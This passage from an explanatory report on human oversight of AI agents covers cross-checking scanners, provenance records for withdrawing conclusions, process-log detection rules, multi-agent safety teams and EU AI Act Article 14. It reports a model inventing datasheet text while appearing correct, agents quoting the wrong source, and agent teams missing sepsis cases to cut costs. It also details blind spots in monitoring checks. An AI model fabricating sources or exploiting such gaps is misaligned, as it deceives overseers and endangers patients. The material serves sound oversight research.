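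If the tools' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the tools will disagree on only 475 runs, and both will be wrong on about 262. Shared errors would cause this drop in disagreements, which leaves less to read and could be mistaken for a sign of quality. Planting runs with known answers can show whether the tools disagree less because they are accurate or because they make the same errors.

Someone also has to compare the results, as the Casey Anthony case showed. An overseer can have software compare every pair of results and can assign a person to resolve the differences.

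### Access to the source behind a summary

A summary is easier to check if each statement links to the passage it describes. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment supports showing people the sources without a verdict. A reviewer can also follow a link to check whether a phrase such as "a workaround for a permissions problem" fits what the agent did.

The links only help if people open them, and a summary can leave out a passage. Software can check whether the quoted words appear in the transcript, which catches invented quotations but not accurate ones that give a false impression.

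### Finding and withdrawing conclusions

When a fault comes to light after the report is finished, the overseer needs to know which conclusions relied on it. A provenance record logs which tool, version, input and source produced each intermediate judgment. To be useful for a recall, it also has to list the earlier judgments each one relied on.

Suppose version 3 of a scanner missed forbidden files whose names contained capital letters. The overseer searches the record for all the runs checked with version 3, then for every summary, count and report that relied on those verdicts, then for whatever relied on those, until nothing new appears. The overseer marks all these results as suspended and tells everyone who received them. After rerunning the corrected scanner on the original transcripts, the overseer confirms or replaces each result and tells the same people what changed.

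The report on Iraq that was never recalled shows what happens without such a procedure. The 24 Danish cases with no surviving telephone data show why someone has to keep the original inputs. Neither example measures how well a provenance record would work.

The record should also include what each reviewer saw before deciding. If a scanner's verdict influenced a reviewer's reading, withdrawing the verdict does not correct the reading. Similarly, a DNA report can still reflect an eyewitness identification after the witness has withdrawn it. Dror recommends documenting every communication between police, laboratories and prosecutors, which would make such influences visible and might discourage some of them.

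To identify the tool, a record needs to include the version of the hosting software and the settings as well as the model's name. During Ye and Lin's study, a change to the software that hosted one of their models, Qwen3.6-27B, left it unable to call tools properly when they came with long specifications. The model was the same, and every request still returned a success code.

### What process logs catch and miss

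A log of each tool call can expose an error that checking the answer would miss. While choosing models for a service that extracts data from datasheets, Ye and Lin found one that gave correct figures without opening the document. A setting that forced the model to answer in a fixed format had also blocked it from calling tools, and it made up the source text. A person discovered this by reading the log.

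The researchers then wrote two rules to detect similar failures in runs that gave the right figure. One flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet, and the other flags a run if the agent navigated it but never searched its text or extracted a table. The rules caught all 50 runs in which the researchers had withheld the relevant tools and flagged none of 207 normal runs.

The perfect detection rate means little, because the planted faults were exactly the ones the rules looked for. Ye and Lin themselves call this detection "by construction". The lack of false alarms is better evidence, but the 207 runs repeat the same 25 figures. If each figure counts as one test, the data are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

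The rules check whether the agent used a tool, not whether it read the right document. To test this, the researchers let two models use every tool normally but made the tools return either nothing or text from a different component's datasheet. In 92 of 100 runs the agents gave no answer, which is encouraging. They answered in the other eight and were wrong every time. Six of those answers accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. One agent, for example, copied a row about a motor driver when the question was about a light sensor, and the log still showed all the expected tool calls.

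Searching the intended datasheet for the agent's quotation caught these readings. But the search matches only exact words, so it would also flag an agent that had read the right datasheet and paraphrased it.

The version of this check in the company's live service had a silent fault of its own. It raised a flag only if the search for the quoted text crashed, not if it ran and found nothing. The absence of a flag was therefore no evidence that the quotations were real. Ye and Lin recommend using such signals to send suspicious runs to a person, not to approve runs automatically.

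All these safeguards depend on one condition: an overseen system must not be able to alter the tools that judge it.

### Who is responsible for checking

Safeguards also fail when everyone assumes someone else is applying them. Gaube and colleagues write that organisations have to assign oversight explicitly, and they divide it into layers. In the 10,000-run example, a reviewer might correct individual verdicts, an engineer might watch for changes in the scanner's error rate, and a compliance officer might make sure both do their jobs.

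In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three experts checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their role and of what the system did badly. The workshops recorded the experts' experiences, not how many errors they caught, but they suggest that "check the AI's work" is too vague an instruction.

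AI agents can have a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

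The teams' programs missed more cases than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share they caught was about 59 percentage points lower. With two of the other models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How well a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

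The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
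|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out what safety required. The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole program and had authority to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

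The last column suggests that a lead helps mainly by making sure that someone tests the result, while the document makes the agents more cautious in general. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour, and it was given each run's final score before it read the transcripts. The researchers told it to support every label with a quotation, but they did not withhold the score until the labels were complete, as sequential unmasking would have done. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

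Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on building software and writing consulting proposals rather than on investigations. The result still fits the Danish case, where detectives, prosecutors and defence lawyers each used telephone records they assumed someone else had checked. An overseer could apply it by naming one person who is responsible for the whole chain and can stop the report. That person becomes a weak point if they rely on the same scanner as everyone else.

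### Article 14 and the limits of awareness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override or stop it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

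*EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that amendments now in force have delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems. The rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. A scanner that a laboratory uses to review its own test runs would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 matters here mainly as a model for arranging oversight.

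Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the duty concerning awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and staffing, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can be read as placing a similar duty on this organisation, though it does not do so explicitly.

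They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to include a notice. Enforcing anything stronger would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to prove from one bad decision that automation bias caused it. In many cases nobody knows what the right decision was. Seeded tests would partly solve this by measuring how often a particular group of overseers accepts answers known to be wrong.

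Dror is more pessimistic and says that awareness does not stop bias. Epstein lists the belief that willpower can overcome bias among the fallacies Dror has identified. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that this goes slightly too far, because their warnings seemed to reduce errors, though not eliminate them. Awareness therefore seems worth having, but a law that requires only awareness would leave much of the problem in place.

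Overseers can also be too suspicious of a system. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider might design a system so that people override it too often, which could harm the people affected by the decisions.

Article 14 has a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This comes close to blind verification, but the text does not expressly require that the second person be kept from knowing the first one's answer. National or EU law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, and a wrong identification in those settings can be especially harmful.

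### Where to spend limited checking time

No overseer can afford every safeguard at every step. A rough way to choose is to estimate how much each hour of checking would reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion:

risk removed per hour = p × e × (1 − r) × c / h

Here p is the chance of a serious error at the step, e is the chance that the error would change the conclusion, and r is the chance that someone would catch it later anyway. The check catches a share c of such errors and takes h hours.

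In the 10,000-run example, the retrieval check is to trace 30 known events to their transcripts. The overseer plants 300 bad runs to check the flagging, and reviewers read all 585 flagged transcripts to check the summaries. The figures in the table are invented but plausible.

| | Retrieval | Flagging | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (p) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance it would change the conclusion (e) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
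| Chance of later detection (r) | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Risk without a check | 4.75% | 7.2% | 2% |
| Share of errors the check catches (c) | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Hours needed (h) | 5 | 60 | 195 |
| Risk removed per hour, in percentage points | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The summary step has the highest error rate, but checking it removes the least risk per hour, because most bad summaries would not change the conclusion and a reviewer who opens the transcript can still catch them. Flagging carries the largest risk, but checking retrieval is so quick that it removes about ten times as much risk per hour as checking flagging. Even if the chance of a serious gap in the archive were only 1%, an hour spent checking retrieval would remove about as much risk as an hour spent checking flagging.

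Checking retrieval first also avoids wasted work. If the overseer discovers missing transcripts at the end, the scan and the summaries have to be redone.

With 100 hours available, the overseer could check retrieval and flagging and have 35 hours left, enough to read about 105 of the 585 flagged transcripts. Most of those 105 should be runs summarized as harmless. Someone will probably open the transcript before acting on a false accusation, but nobody has a reason to look again at a run that was wrongly cleared.
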